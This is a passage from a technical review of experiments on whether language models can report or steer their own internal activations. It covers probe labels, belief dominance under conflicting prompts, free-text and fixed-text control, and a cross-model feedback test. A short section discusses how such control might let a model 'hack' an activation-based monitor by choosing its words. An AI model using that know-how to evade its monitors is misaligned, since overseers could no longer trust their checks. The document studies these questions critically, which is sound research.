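A reviewer raised the related concern that there were fewer sentences than entries in an activation vector, which leaves the direction underdetermined. Singh and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with enough sentences. The prompt no longer fitted into the Llama models, so they used Qwen-2.5-7B-1M, which is built for very long inputs. Accuracy was again high for the moral labels and low for the control. This makes a shortage of examples alone a less plausible explanation, but it doesn't resolve the variance problem. By the formula for prototype learning, sixteen times as many examples make up for only a fourfold drop in variance, and the gap between early and late components can be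 much larger than that.

Accuracy near the baseline rules out strong reporting but not weak reporting. If 60% of sentences fall into one cluster, a model that always names that cluster scores 60%. A model that correctly labels 60% of the sentences in each cluster also scores 60%, but its answers carry some information about the projection. Averaging the accuracies for the two clusters would distinguish these models, since the first would score 50% and the second 60%.

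The original interpretation is still unsupported. The models did well when the labels had a familiar meaning and badly when they had none, as one would expect if they were classifying sentences by content. An advocate of introspection could reply that the models have access to low-variance projections but fail to learn which one the task requires, but it would take another experiment to show that they have this access.

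A fairer control would use directions that match the moral one in variance and that a good text-only learner can't predict. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) later went some way towards this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They draw random directions from fixed bands of principal components, and others from the part of the activations that a separate sentence encoder can't reconstruct from the words, but they use them to study activation control.

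### Why Ji-An and colleagues speak of metacognition

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Besides the concession about standard in-context learning in their first version, Ji-An and colleagues say in a footnote that they use words such as "thought" and "metacognition" without implying consciousness or human-like mechanisms. They present their method as a way to quantify metacognition and leave its definition to others.

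They keep the word because psychology distinguishes a first-order process, which performs a task, from a second-order process, which monitors how the first is going. They illustrate this with an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers saw that the model used several internal mechanisms to add 36 and 59, including one that responds to sums near 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described steps that didn't match and left out that mechanism, which it could use but not report.

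Ji-An and colleagues argue that labels computed from activations let experimenters make this distinction. Experimenters can choose one first-order quantity, in principle even the mechanism for sums near 92, and measure how well the model reports it. Ji-An and colleagues consider whatever produces the correct report to be second-order.

The first half of this is a real advantage of the method, and the embedding classifiers don't undermine it. The problem is the last step. Suppose researchers measure your pupils as you look at a series of photographs, mark each photograph 1 if your pupils open wide and 0 if they don't, and ask you to predict the mark for a new one. You would soon notice that dark pictures tend to get a 1, and you could predict the marks well without any sense of what your pupils are doing. The researchers know exactly which bodily quantity the marks stand for, but that doesn't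 make you aware of it.

The sentences on which the probe and the human label disagree could help separate the effect of the activation along the probe direction from that of cues in the text, but neither Ji-An and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report the models' accuracy on those sentences alone. Xiong and colleagues, who include three of the researchers who introduced the task, describe it in their abstract as in-context classification with labels defined by the model's internal representations, and do not mention metacognition there.

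## Reporting which of two conflicting beliefs dominates

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the labelled-example method of Ji-An and colleagues to conflicts between a fact a model learned in training and a claim in its prompt. For example, a prompt might state that according to Encyclopedia Britannica the capital of France is Rome, then ask for the capital of France. The model's training supports Paris, while the prompt supports Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's activations and tested whether the model could report the result. It is harder for a reader to judge from the prompt how firmly a model will hold on to the learned fact than to judge whether a sentence describes a kind act.

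The experiment helps test a proposed indicator of consciousness, though Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues stress that meeting it would not prove that a model is conscious. They use "belief" to mean any representation of a candidate answer that arises in response to the prompt, so the model has a belief about Rome even if it then answers "Paris".

### Measuring belief dominance

The models were Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. The questions came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with false alternatives, and the researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted the true fact. Each model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer, Llama for about 100 tokens and Gemma for about 70. The researchers recorded the activations at every token of this reasoning.

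To find out what a recorded vector encodes, they used Patchscopes, a technique in which the model itself turns the vector into words. They start a separate run on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replace the activations of the token "x" with the recorded vector, and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Rome, the vector counts as encoding Rome. They repeat this with every tenth layer as the place where the vector goes in. For the vector $h_i^{l}$ at token $i$ and layer $l$, and a candidate answer $b$, the score is

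$$\psi(h_i^{l}, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any continuation contains } b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Belief dominance is the average of these scores over the reasoning $g$, which has $|g|$ tokens, and over $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L} \sum_{i} \sum_{l} \psi(h_i^{l}, b)$$

For their main comparisons of the two answers, the researchers used about a quarter of the layers, in the middle-to-upper part of the model, and only the tokens at which either answer appeared. For example, three such tokens and four layers would give 12 vectors. If Rome appeared in the continuations of six vectors and Paris in the continuations of three, Rome's belief dominance would be 0.5 and Paris's 0.25, so Rome would dominate by 0.25.

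The measure responds to the prompt as it should. With no contradiction, the remembered answer led by a median of 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the remembered answer's lead shrank to 0.21 in Llama, and in Gemma the false answer led by 0.35. The representations also affect what the model does. Adding a vector encoding the answer the model had not chosen moved its preference toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance.

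The written reasoning usually names the answers, which weakens this measure. A vector recorded at the word "Rome" will tend to produce text about Rome, so belief dominance may partly reflect how often the model wrote each name. Averaging over the whole reasoning keeps one passing mention from deciding the result but doesn't remove this problem. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the generated text to future work.

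### Three labels, and what the model has to predict

The researchers sorted the values into three groups, labelled 1 (low), 2 (middle) and 3 (high), using k-means clustering, which looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's average. Paris and Rome were labelled in separate experiments, so the model never has to report which one dominates.

In each experiment, the model saw 30 labelled questions, ten per label, and then labelled a new one. The instructions told it to answer the question first but also to "only output the integer label", so it wrote no reasoning.

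This matters because the labels describe the model's activations during reasoning that it produced in an earlier run and does not produce this time. At best, the model is forecasting how it would reason, perhaps from its first reaction to the question, rather than monitoring a current state.

On the factual questions, Llama's accuracy was 0.46 for the remembered answer and 0.54 for the false one, and Gemma's was 0.48 and 0.42. Guessing evenly among three labels would give 0.33. A harder task used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", where the competing beliefs are that "it" refers to the bee or to the flower. Gemma scored 0.39 and 0.43 on this task. Llama scored 0.34 to 0.35, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, possibly because its values were so close together that the three groups hardly differed.

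### Injecting the false answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then changed the model's activations while leaving the text alone. They took a vector $h'$ that encoded the false answer and added it to the activations $h$ at one layer, at every token of the question after the false answer's mention. They then rescaled the result to its original length:

$$h \leftarrow (h + 2h')\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + 2h' \rVert}$$

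On the factual questions, "high" labels became more common for the false answer, and "low" labels became more common for the remembered answer. In Gemma, the share of "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and the share of "low" labels for the remembered answer rose from 48% to 58%. In Llama, the first share rose from 7% to 24% and the second from 23% to 73%. On the pronoun task, the effect was mixed in Gemma and absent in Llama.

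The researchers argue that this rules out superficial pattern matching, because the model's labels changed while the text stayed the same. The opposite movements fit their interpretation, since the labels would move this way if the model were accurately reporting a stronger belief in Rome and a weaker one in Paris.

But the argument only rules out a predictor outside the model, since the model's own pattern matching also depends on its activations. For example, the model may have learned from the examples that famous cities tend to get a 3. To apply that rule, it must recognise the city from its activations, which the injection changes. If $h$ and $h'$ are about equally long, the injected vector outweighs the original two to one, so the rule could easily give a different result.

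The researchers report no control with a random vector or a vector for an unrelated city, so a disturbance of that size in any direction could have caused some of the shift. They also don't report measuring belief dominance again after the injection, so it is unknown whether the labels changed to the correct ones.

### How much two names give away

Singh and colleagues tested whether the names in a question are enough to predict the labels, much as they had tested averaged word embeddings for moral sentences. They trained one linear classifier on the layer-0 embeddings of the subject and the false answer (France and Rome), and another on those of the true and false answers (Paris and Rome). Neither classifier received the rest of the prompt, so their inputs contained no evidence of a conflict.

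The table compares their accuracy with the language models' accuracy on the factual questions. In the lower half, each label is equally common in the test set.

| | Llama, remembered answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, remembered answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original label frequencies** | | | | |
| Language model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
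| True and false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Always the commonest label | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| **Equal label frequencies** | | | | |
| Language model | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| True and false answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Always the same label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The classifiers outscored the language models in every comparison. On the balanced test, Llama's best score drops from 0.54 to 0.39, so much of the higher score probably came from favouring a common label. All four language model scores stay slightly above one third.

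Singh and colleagues suggest that names alone help predict the outcome of a conflict between memory and prompt because the classifiers pick up on how common the names are. Earlier work makes this plausible. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's answers about a person, place or thing change, on average, when different statements precede the question. In the model they studied most closely, the answers changed less for names that were likely to be familiar from training. In their example, the training data contains a lot about the hostility between Harry and Voldemort, which conflicts with a prompt saying that Harry hugged Voldemort, but nothing that conflicts with a prompt saying that Susie hugged Alia.

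The comparison still favours the classifiers, which trained on 450 labelled examples while the language models saw 30. Information may also have leaked between the training and test data. The 900 prompts seem to be 300 questions in three versions each: one asserts the false answer, one attributes it to a reliable source and one to an unreliable source. Singh and colleagues split the prompts at random and don't mention keeping versions of a question together. If they didn't, about three quarters of the test prompts had another version in the training half, with the same names. A classifier could then score well partly by remembering individual questions, which a model with 30 examples could seldom do. Training the classifiers on the same 30 examples, with all versions of a question on one side of the split, would show whether the models could have learned as much from the names.

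Still, the names carry information about the labels, and the language models may have used it, which casts doubt on the injection test. Singh and colleagues point out that the model may compute its label directly from the two names. The injection would then disturb that computation and shift the label without any self-monitoring. Disturbance alone doesn't explain why the labels for the two answers moved in opposite directions. But a vector for Rome makes Rome more prominent in the model's processing of the question, so a rule based on each name's prominence would produce the same pattern.

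### Separating the two readings

The two explanations make different predictions when the names stay the same but belief dominance changes. The existing data include such cases. In Gemma, the false answer led by a median of 0.22 when the prompt attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post and 0.40 when the prompt attributed it to a reliable source. In Llama, the remembered answer led by 0.27 and 0.20 in the same two conditions. A rule based only on names would have to give every version of a question the same label. If the model's labels rose and fell with the measured values across versions, the names could not be the whole explanation. Neither group reports this comparison.

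The source would still be an input cue, because "Reddit" and "Britannica" appear in the prompt. A decisive test would keep all the words the same, let the activations differ for natural reasons, and check whether the label follows the measured value.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment on a simpler report. Their models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then said whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. In one run, the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, and the model answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to the document. In another, the document was a sentence about melting snow, and the model gave the same answer but attributed it to its own knowledge. Before asking about the source, the researchers copied the stored keys and values of the question and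 answer from one run into the other. They left the text unchanged, including the snow sentence. In all four models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, every report switched to match the run that supplied the keys and values. Replacing the document instead never changed a report.

In the two smaller models, shifting the stored values along directions fitted to the difference between such runs reversed at least 98.9% of the reports at a suitable strength. Shifts of the same size along random directions, a kind of control that the injection test lacks, reversed at most 1.1%.

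Here the names and the visible text cannot explain the switch. Someone reading the altered transcript would see a document about snow and conclude that the model had answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored state records that the model relied on the document or only that the document contained the answer. They also kept only runs in which the unaltered report was as expected, so the results don't show how accurate such reports are in general.

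The same swap could test reports of which belief dominates. Researchers could take the Britannica and Reddit versions of one question, make the two prompts equally long, and copy the keys and values of the final question from one into the other. If the label moved toward the measurement from the run that supplied them, and copying in unrelated states did not have this effect, a rule about names could not explain the shift. If the label did not move, the reports would probably depend on the names or the visible source.

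Models do seem to contain the information such a report would need. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear classifiers can detect from a model's activations whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, even for kinds of conflict the classifiers were not trained on. Models make little use of this information when they describe their own answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven frontier models whether a user's suggestion had affected their answer, and checked their statements by asking the question again without the suggestion. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5 mini said the suggestion had affected its answer in 71% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and in 65% of those where it had not.

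## Moving the projection by choosing what to write

In free-text control, the model writes its own sentence to imitate label 0 or label 1. The instruction works if sentences written for label 1 lie further along the probe direction than sentences written for label 0. They did in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments, most clearly for the regression direction. It is harder to tell whether the model needed access to its own activations, since it could also have succeeded by writing the right kind of sentence.

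### How far the projections moved

Cohen's $d$ again measures the effect. It is the gap between the two mean projections divided by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose a model writes three sentences for each label. Those for label 1 project to 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and those for label 0 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The means are 1.1 and 0.8, both standard deviations are 0.2, and $d = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5$. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a $d$ of 1.5 means that a random label-1 sentence lies further along the direction than a random label-0 sentence 86% of the time. For a $d$ of 0.5 the figure is 64%, and for a $d$ of 0 it is 50%. With 100 sentences per label, a model with no control over the projection would usually produce a $d$ between −0.28 and 0.28 by chance.

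Because $d$ divides by the spread, it also depends on how varied the sentences are. If the model in the example wrote more uniform sentences, so that the standard deviations fell to 0.1 but the means stayed the same, $d$ would double to 3. This matters when comparing free-text with fixed-text control, because the fixed-text sentences are drawn at random from a dataset and may vary more than a model's own writing.

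Ji-An and colleagues give the most detail on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, halfway up the model. The effect there was largest for the regression direction. Activations moved more along early principal components, such as the 2nd, than along late ones, such as the 512th. Variance alone didn't explain the differences among the 1st component, the 2nd component and the regression direction. The effects grew with the number of examples in the prompt.

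For the regression direction, effects were generally larger in deeper layers and in larger models, and larger in Llama 3 than in Qwen 2.5 at similar size and relative depth. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, could sometimes push its projections beyond the range that sentences normally produce when the model is given no instruction.

Ji-An and colleagues also traced where in the model the effect builds up. They took the regression direction from one layer and projected the activations of every other layer onto it. The gap between the projections under the two instructions grew up to the layer the direction came from, stayed roughly level after that, and shrank sharply at the last layer. They suggest that the last layer actively erases the control signal.

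An ordinary kind sentence might produce the same profile, though. A model processes a sentence's meaning over many layers, and its last layer prepares a prediction of the next token. The sentence's moral tone may no longer matter much for that prediction. Repeating the analysis on kind and cruel sentences from the dataset, with no instruction to imitate anything, would show whether the profile is related to control.

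### Does the model move the direction it was asked to move?

A kinder sentence may also differ from a crueller one in topic and wording, so its activations will shift along many directions besides the morality direction. Ji-An and colleagues therefore measured each prompt's effect on all the directions they tested. For directions other than the target, they ignored the sign of the effect, because the labels don't determine which way the activations should shift along them.

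They then defined control precision as the effect on the target divided by the average effect on all components. If $d_{g \to k}$ is the effect on component $k$ of a prompt whose labels come from component $g$, and there are $K$ components,

$$\text{precision}(g) = \frac{|d_{g \to g}|}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|d_{g \to k}|}$$

For example, a prompt might move its target component by 0.6 and four others by 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average across all five is 0.4, so the precision is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, even though one of the other components moved further than the target.

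Ji-An and colleagues set the threshold for precise control at 1. In the free-text task, average precision was above 1 for the components they tested up to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the same result. They therefore estimate that the "metacognitively controllable space" has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with the 4,096 entries of an activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B. The range is wide because they tested no component between the 32nd and the 128th.

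I find this estimate hard to defend, because a direction can score well on precision even when the model does not target it. The invented numbers below describe a model that writes the same two sentences regardless of which component the labels come from.

| Source of the labels | Effect on component 1 | Effect on component 8 | Effect on component 128 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
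| Component 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Component 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The labels don't affect this model's behavior, yet component 1 gets a precision of 1.6 because it moves easily. To find out whether the model targets component 1, one has to check down the column whether labels from component 1 move it more than other labels do.

Ji-An and colleagues also made this comparison, and their result fits poorly with the idea of a controllable space. Prompts with labels from an early component were usually less effective at moving that component than prompts with labels from other directions. The comparison slightly favours the other prompts, because movement in either direction counts for them. Still, a model that could sense and adjust its projection along a component should move it most effectively when the labels describe that component.

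The result is less surprising if the model works from the text. Labels from the regression direction follow a familiar moral distinction, so the model can write emphatically kind or cruel sentences, which may well also differ along the 1st component as a side effect. Labels from the 1st component may only vaguely indicate what separates the two groups, so the model's sentences will be less distinctive. Someone who believes in self-access could answer that the model can move the component but doesn't recognise it from the labels. That is possible, but then precision would measure recognition as much as control.

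Counting dimensions this way can also overstate a model's control. A 32-dimensional space should allow 32 independent movements. If a model can only make its sentences kinder or crueller, that one change will still shift many components, and each will look controllable when tested by itself. Showing independent control would require something like asking the model to raise one component while keeping another steady.

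### The written sentence may do all the work

Aoki and colleagues object that a model can pass the free-text test just by writing a sentence that resembles the examples. If the examples labelled 1 describe decent behaviour, the model can write another sentence about kindness. Words like "help" and "kind" are typical of descriptions of acceptable conduct, so the projection rises as instructed without the model needing to know about the projection.

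The objection rests on what Aoki and colleagues call strict privileged access. A model has such access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot reliably do so. Labels that follow morality don't meet this definition, because an observer could read the same examples, find the same rule and write an equally suitable sentence.

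All the main results fit this account. More examples make the rule clearer, and a larger model should be better at both finding the rule and writing to it. Models control the regression direction best because its rule is the most familiar. The account also covers the extreme projections of Llama-3.1-70B, since the dataset consists mostly of everyday conduct and a model that is free to write can describe something much kinder or much crueller. Principal components have no such obvious rule, but Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input match the models' own predictions of activation labels, so the text may offer a writer useful cues for those components too.

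The objection also affects what the results mean for safety. Ji-An and colleagues compare the regression direction to a monitor that checks a model's activations for immorality, and they argue that successful free-text control lets a model "hack" the monitor by choosing moral words. But if a model writes a kind sentence and the monitor registers kindness, the monitor is correct. It fails only if a harmful sentence gets a harmless score. Ji-An and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they discuss realistic cases, where a model may also have to pass a check on its output and so must choose its words carefully. They expect this to be harder than the free-text task but easier than shifting activations when someone else has fixed the words.

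The earlier results would look the same whether a model wrote a kind sentence because it recognised a moral pattern or because it somehow sensed which sentences would raise its projection, so they can't show which explanation is true. Aoki and colleagues claim only that these results can't exclude the first. Their own experiments held the sentence constant, so they don't show how a model chooses its words when it is free to.

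### Letting another model write

Baldelli and colleagues tested this by separating the model that writes (the writer) from the model whose activations are measured (the subject). If a model uses access to its own activations to choose its sentences, it should move its own score further than another equally skilled model could.

In the first message of the task, the researchers tell the writer to produce one sentence of 10 to 20 words per turn and to make a score as high, or as low, as possible. They pass each sentence to the subject as if the subject had written it, along with the conversation so far. They compute the score from the subject's activations over the sentence and show it to the writer, who then tries again. The first sentence is fixed and comes from a collection of web text. Its score is near the middle of the scale so that later scores can move in either direction. A session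 lasts 20 turns.

This design is closer to neurofeedback in people than Ji-An and colleagues' design is, because after the first turn the writer sees scores for what it has just tried. The task can also be frustrating, because similar sentences can get very different scores. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B was writing for itself and trying to maximise a score. Its opening sentence, about subcontractors, got 61. It then wrote about an ancient library whose secrets could change history, and got 78. The next sentence was similar, about a glowing artifact that seemed to whisper ancient secrets, but the score fell to 21.

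The experiment used five models: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model wrote for all five subjects, including itself, which gives 25 pairs. The researchers tested every pair with 20 opening sentences, 42 different scores and both goals. In half of the sessions, they also told the writer what the score measured. Each session had a control that was identical except that the displayed scores were random numbers from 0 to 100. Including the controls, there were 168,000 sessions.

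The control sessions are needed because activations drift as a conversation gets longer. A writer may also produce more dramatic sentences because someone asked for a high score. Both happen with random scores too, so subtracting the control session removes them and leaves the effect of informative scores.

### Scores that are hard to guess from the text

Any writer could easily raise a score that measures morality, so doing so would reveal little about self-access. Baldelli and colleagues therefore mostly used readouts (functions of the activations) whose connection to the text is obscure. Singh and colleagues had earlier trained a probe on shuffled labels for the same reason. Baldelli and colleagues read the activations about one third and two thirds of the way through the subject model.

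Thirty of the 42 readouts measure how closely the activations align with some direction $v$. Instead of a plain projection, they use the cosine of the angle between $v$ and each token's activations $h_j$, after subtracting the average activation $\mu$ over 20,000 sentences:

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \cos(h_j - \mu,\, v)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. The cosine depends on an activation vector's direction but not its length, so a few tokens with unusually large activations can't dominate the score.

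Six of these directions, included for comparison, come from ordinary probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Another twelve are random directions within bands of principal components, from the 20th to about the 3,000th. For each band and depth, the researchers drew 100 candidates and kept the two whose scores were hardest to predict from simple features such as sentence length, word length and the probability the subject assigned to the sentence.

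For the next twelve directions, they used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors summarising their content. They fitted a linear map from these vectors to the subject's average activations and took the directions from the part of the activations that the map failed to predict. The text still determines the activations along such a direction, but a linear function of the summary vector predicts them poorly.

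The remaining twelve readouts describe the path that the activations trace from one token to the next, instead of using a fixed direction. If three tokens in a two-dimensional toy model have activations $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the path turns by 90 degrees at the second token. One readout is the average of these angles over the sentence, and it is hard to imagine what a person would write to increase it. Others use longer steps, the change from one step to the next, or the difference in turning between depths.

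The researchers rescaled every readout so that its median over a reference set of sentences is 50 and its 1st and 99th percentiles are 100 points apart. If scores are roughly normally distributed, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points.

### Separating a writer's skill from access to itself

For each goal, Baldelli and colleagues define the control effect $\tau$ as the score in the real sessions minus the score in the control sessions, averaged over opening sentences and readouts. They then take the difference between the two goals:

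$$\tau^{\max} - \tau^{\min}$$

Suppose that by the last turn of the maximise sessions, the average score is 62 with real feedback and 52 with random feedback, so $\tau^{\max} = 10$. In the minimise sessions, the averages are 47 and 53, so $\tau^{\min} = -6$. The difference between the two effects is 16 points. Taking the difference removes one more source of error. Real scores are more consistent from turn to turn than random ones, and this alone might change how a model writes. If this consistency raised the average score with real feedback by 3 points under both goals, the two effects would be 13 and −3, and the difference would still be 16.

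A large difference shows that the scores moved as instructed, but not why. To look for self-access, the researchers first flip the sign of the minimise effects, so that a positive number always means movement in the instructed direction. In the example, the effects become 10 and 6. They then assume that the effect of a writer $W$ on a different model $S$ is a sum:

$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

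The constant $m$ is the average over all pairs of different models. The term $a_W$ is the writer's skill relative to the others, and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's scores move, whoever writes. The researchers estimate these terms only from the 20 pairs in which writer and subject differ. They use them to predict how far each model should move its own score, then subtract this prediction from the actual shift. The difference is the self-advantage, which they call the diagonal excess.

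The following invented example has three models. Each row is a writer and each column a subject.

| | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Writer B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Writer C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Model A moves its own score by 15 points, while B and C move A's score by 7 and 3. Part of this gap exists because A is also the best writer for the other subjects. On subject C, A beats writer B by 4 points, so we would expect A to move its own score by 4 more than B's 7, or 11. On subject B, A beats writer C by 8 points, which gives the same prediction, $3 + 8 = 11$. A's self-advantage is therefore $15 - 11 = 4$ points. B and C have no self-advantage, since they move their own scores exactly as far as predicted.

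In the real experiment, two of the five models moved their own scores. By turn 20, the effect in the instructed direction was 24 points for Gemma-4-31B and 11 points for Qwen3.5-27B, or about 1.1 and 0.5 standard deviations of the reference sentences' scores. The other three stayed within one point of zero. These figures compare real with random feedback. The gap between maximise and minimise sessions includes movement in both directions, so it would be twice as large for a model that moved its scores equally far each way.

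However, Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. The additive fit predicted their effects on their own scores, and no model had a self-advantage significantly above zero. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the effects come at least partly from learning from the conversation which sentences move the score.

#### How a writer could succeed without understanding the score

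An outside writer can raise a score substantially without knowing what it measures, by trying different sentences and going back to the one that did best. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, the best of 19 unrelated sentences will on average lie about 40 points above the mean. A writer that repeated that sentence on turn 20 would beat Gemma's 24 points, provided the sentence kept its score. In practice, a score also depends on the conversation before it (a caveat included in the instructions), so the gain from repetition would be smaller.

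Some evidence suggests that the successful models did something like this. Qwen repeated its previous sentence word for word in 28.5% of cases and Gemma in 21.6%, compared with 14.9% for GPT-OSS, 1.8% for Mistral and zero for OLMo. These figures include the sessions with random scores and cover only five models, so they don't establish that repetition caused the success. It would be more informative to check whether the models repeated high-scoring sentences more often than low-scoring ones.

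### What the additive fit assumes

In the sum, a good writer gets the same number of extra points on every subject. It might be more natural to multiply skill by susceptibility, because a writer with no skill won't move any subject's score, however susceptible the subject is. There is some sign of this in the results, since Mistral and OLMo didn't move any subject's scores.

If skill and susceptibility do multiply, an additive fit can overstate or understate the self-advantage. Take three writers with skills of 4, 2 and 0, whose own scores have susceptibilities of 3, 2 and 1. The most skilled writer would move its own score by $4 \times 3 = 12$ points, but an additive fit to the other pairs predicts 8, which leaves a false self-advantage of 4. If the susceptibilities are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the same writer moves its own score by 4 points and the prediction is still 8, so a real self-advantage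 of up to 4 points would go unnoticed. The bias therefore depends on whether the best writers are also the most susceptible subjects.

Baldelli and colleagues compare the fit's predictions with the observed effects for all pairs. The models' effects on themselves are sometimes above and sometimes below the predictions, and deviate from them no more than the effects on other models do. A large hidden advantage is therefore unlikely, but the fit's errors could obscure a small one.

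The researchers also make the test stricter by replacing any negative effect the fit predicts with zero. Otherwise, a model that left its own score unchanged would get credit for an advantage merely because the fit predicted that the score would move the wrong way. This replacement can only reduce the measured self-advantage.

The evidence also comes mainly from two of the five models. The other three hardly moved their own scores, so the test couldn't show whether they have any access to their own internal states. Averaging over 42 readouts could hide an advantage that exists for only a few of them.

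A subtler limitation is that the outside writer has activations of its own. Suppose Gemma chooses its words by sensing from the inside how positive a sentence feels. If Qwen represents positive sentences in a similar way, Gemma's choices will move Qwen's score too. In the fit, Gemma's self-access would then look like writing skill. People do much the same when they judge whether a joke will amuse a friend by whether it amuses them. So the experiment tests for privileged access, in the sense of an advantage over outsiders, but it can't show whether writers consult their own states at all. This problem is probably smaller for the random directions and the path measurements, which are specific to one subject's activations, than for the sentiment probe.

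The test also used different models and a different kind of feedback from the original study, so it doesn't settle what happened there. Researchers could apply the same method to the original prompts by giving Llama's labelled sentences to Qwen and having Qwen write the imitation. They would then run Llama on Qwen's text and project its activations onto the probe direction. If Qwen's sentences moved Llama's projection as far as Llama's own did, after allowing for differences in skill, the case for self-access in free-text control would be very weak.

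A subject might also influence its score without writing anything, by processing a sentence differently depending on the goal. The self-advantage doesn't capture this, because the subject could do it whoever wrote the sentence, and the fit would count it as susceptibility. But if Gemma or Qwen could shift their scores substantially this way, the scores should have moved as instructed even when an unskilled writer, Mistral or OLMo, wrote the sentences, and they didn't. An effect of a point or two would be easy to miss in these sessions, because scores differ by far more than that from sentence to sentence. Finding it requires keeping the words the same.

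## Moving the projection while the text stays fixed

In fixed-text control the experimenters choose the words, so a model can't raise its projection by writing a kinder sentence. Suppose they run one sentence through a model twice, once after an instruction to imitate label 1 and once after an instruction to imitate label 0. The embeddings are the same both times. If $\bar u_1^{(m)}$ and $\bar u_0^{(m)}$ are what layer $m$ adds under the two instructions, averaged over the sentence, the projections at layer $l$ differ by

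$$w \cdot \big(\bar h_1^{(l)} - \bar h_0^{(l)}\big) = w \cdot \sum_{m=1}^{l} \big(\bar u_1^{(m)} - \bar u_0^{(m)}\big)$$

The text is the same in each case, so its effect cancels out. Any remaining difference must come from attention to the earlier part of the transcript, the only thing that changed.

That rules out the simplest explanation but leaves others, because context also changes activations. For example, a sentence about a sharp knife produces different activations in a recipe than in a crime story, and we wouldn't call that difference self-control.

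### Imitating a label with someone else's words

Ji-An and colleagues used the same prompts as in free-text control but inserted a random sentence from the dataset as the reply. The projections still moved toward the requested label. The effects were much smaller than with free text, but they were again stronger in deeper layers and larger models. Control precision was also lower throughout, though it again averaged above 1 for the components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th.

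Some of the drop in size may come from Cohen's $d$, which shrinks when the sentences vary a lot, as random dataset sentences do. If their projections have a standard deviation of 0.5, an instruction that raises every one of them by 0.1 gives a $d$ of only 0.2. Measuring each sentence under both instructions and analysing the differences would be more sensitive.

The effect was close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that these layers may fail to interpret the instruction or act on it. This is unsurprising given the architecture. To imitate label 1, a model has to connect the digit in the instruction with the examples that carry it and work out what those examples have in common. Heads in the first layer read only embeddings, which contain neither the connection nor the common feature.

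As with free text, the effect on the regression direction grew up to the layer the direction came from, then stayed level (except for the direction from the first layer) until it fell sharply at the last layer. With free text, a kind sentence might have produced this profile by itself, but here the sentences were random, so the rise must come from the prompt. The fall could mean that the last layer erases the control signal, but $d$ also falls if that layer adds a lot of unrelated variation along the direction, for example while preparing the next word.

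### Planning one sentence while another appears

Aoki and colleagues argue that dictating a model's words doesn't stop it from planning different ones. By the time the reply begins, the model has read many labelled examples and an instruction to imitate one label. If that label marked decent behaviour, the model has probably begun to prepare a sentence about decent behaviour. The experimenters then insert a sentence about, say, stealing. Attention heads at the inserted tokens can still use what the model computed before the reply began, so the projection may rise because of the sentence the model was about to write.

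According to this objection, the activations did move while the words stayed the same, but the model didn't need any special knowledge of the probe direction to move them. Anyone who reads the prompt can tell that the target is something like the kind examples, so identifying the target doesn't require privileged access.

The explanation may not even need planning. The instruction could make the model attend more to the examples with the requested label, and their content would then affect how it processes the next sentence.

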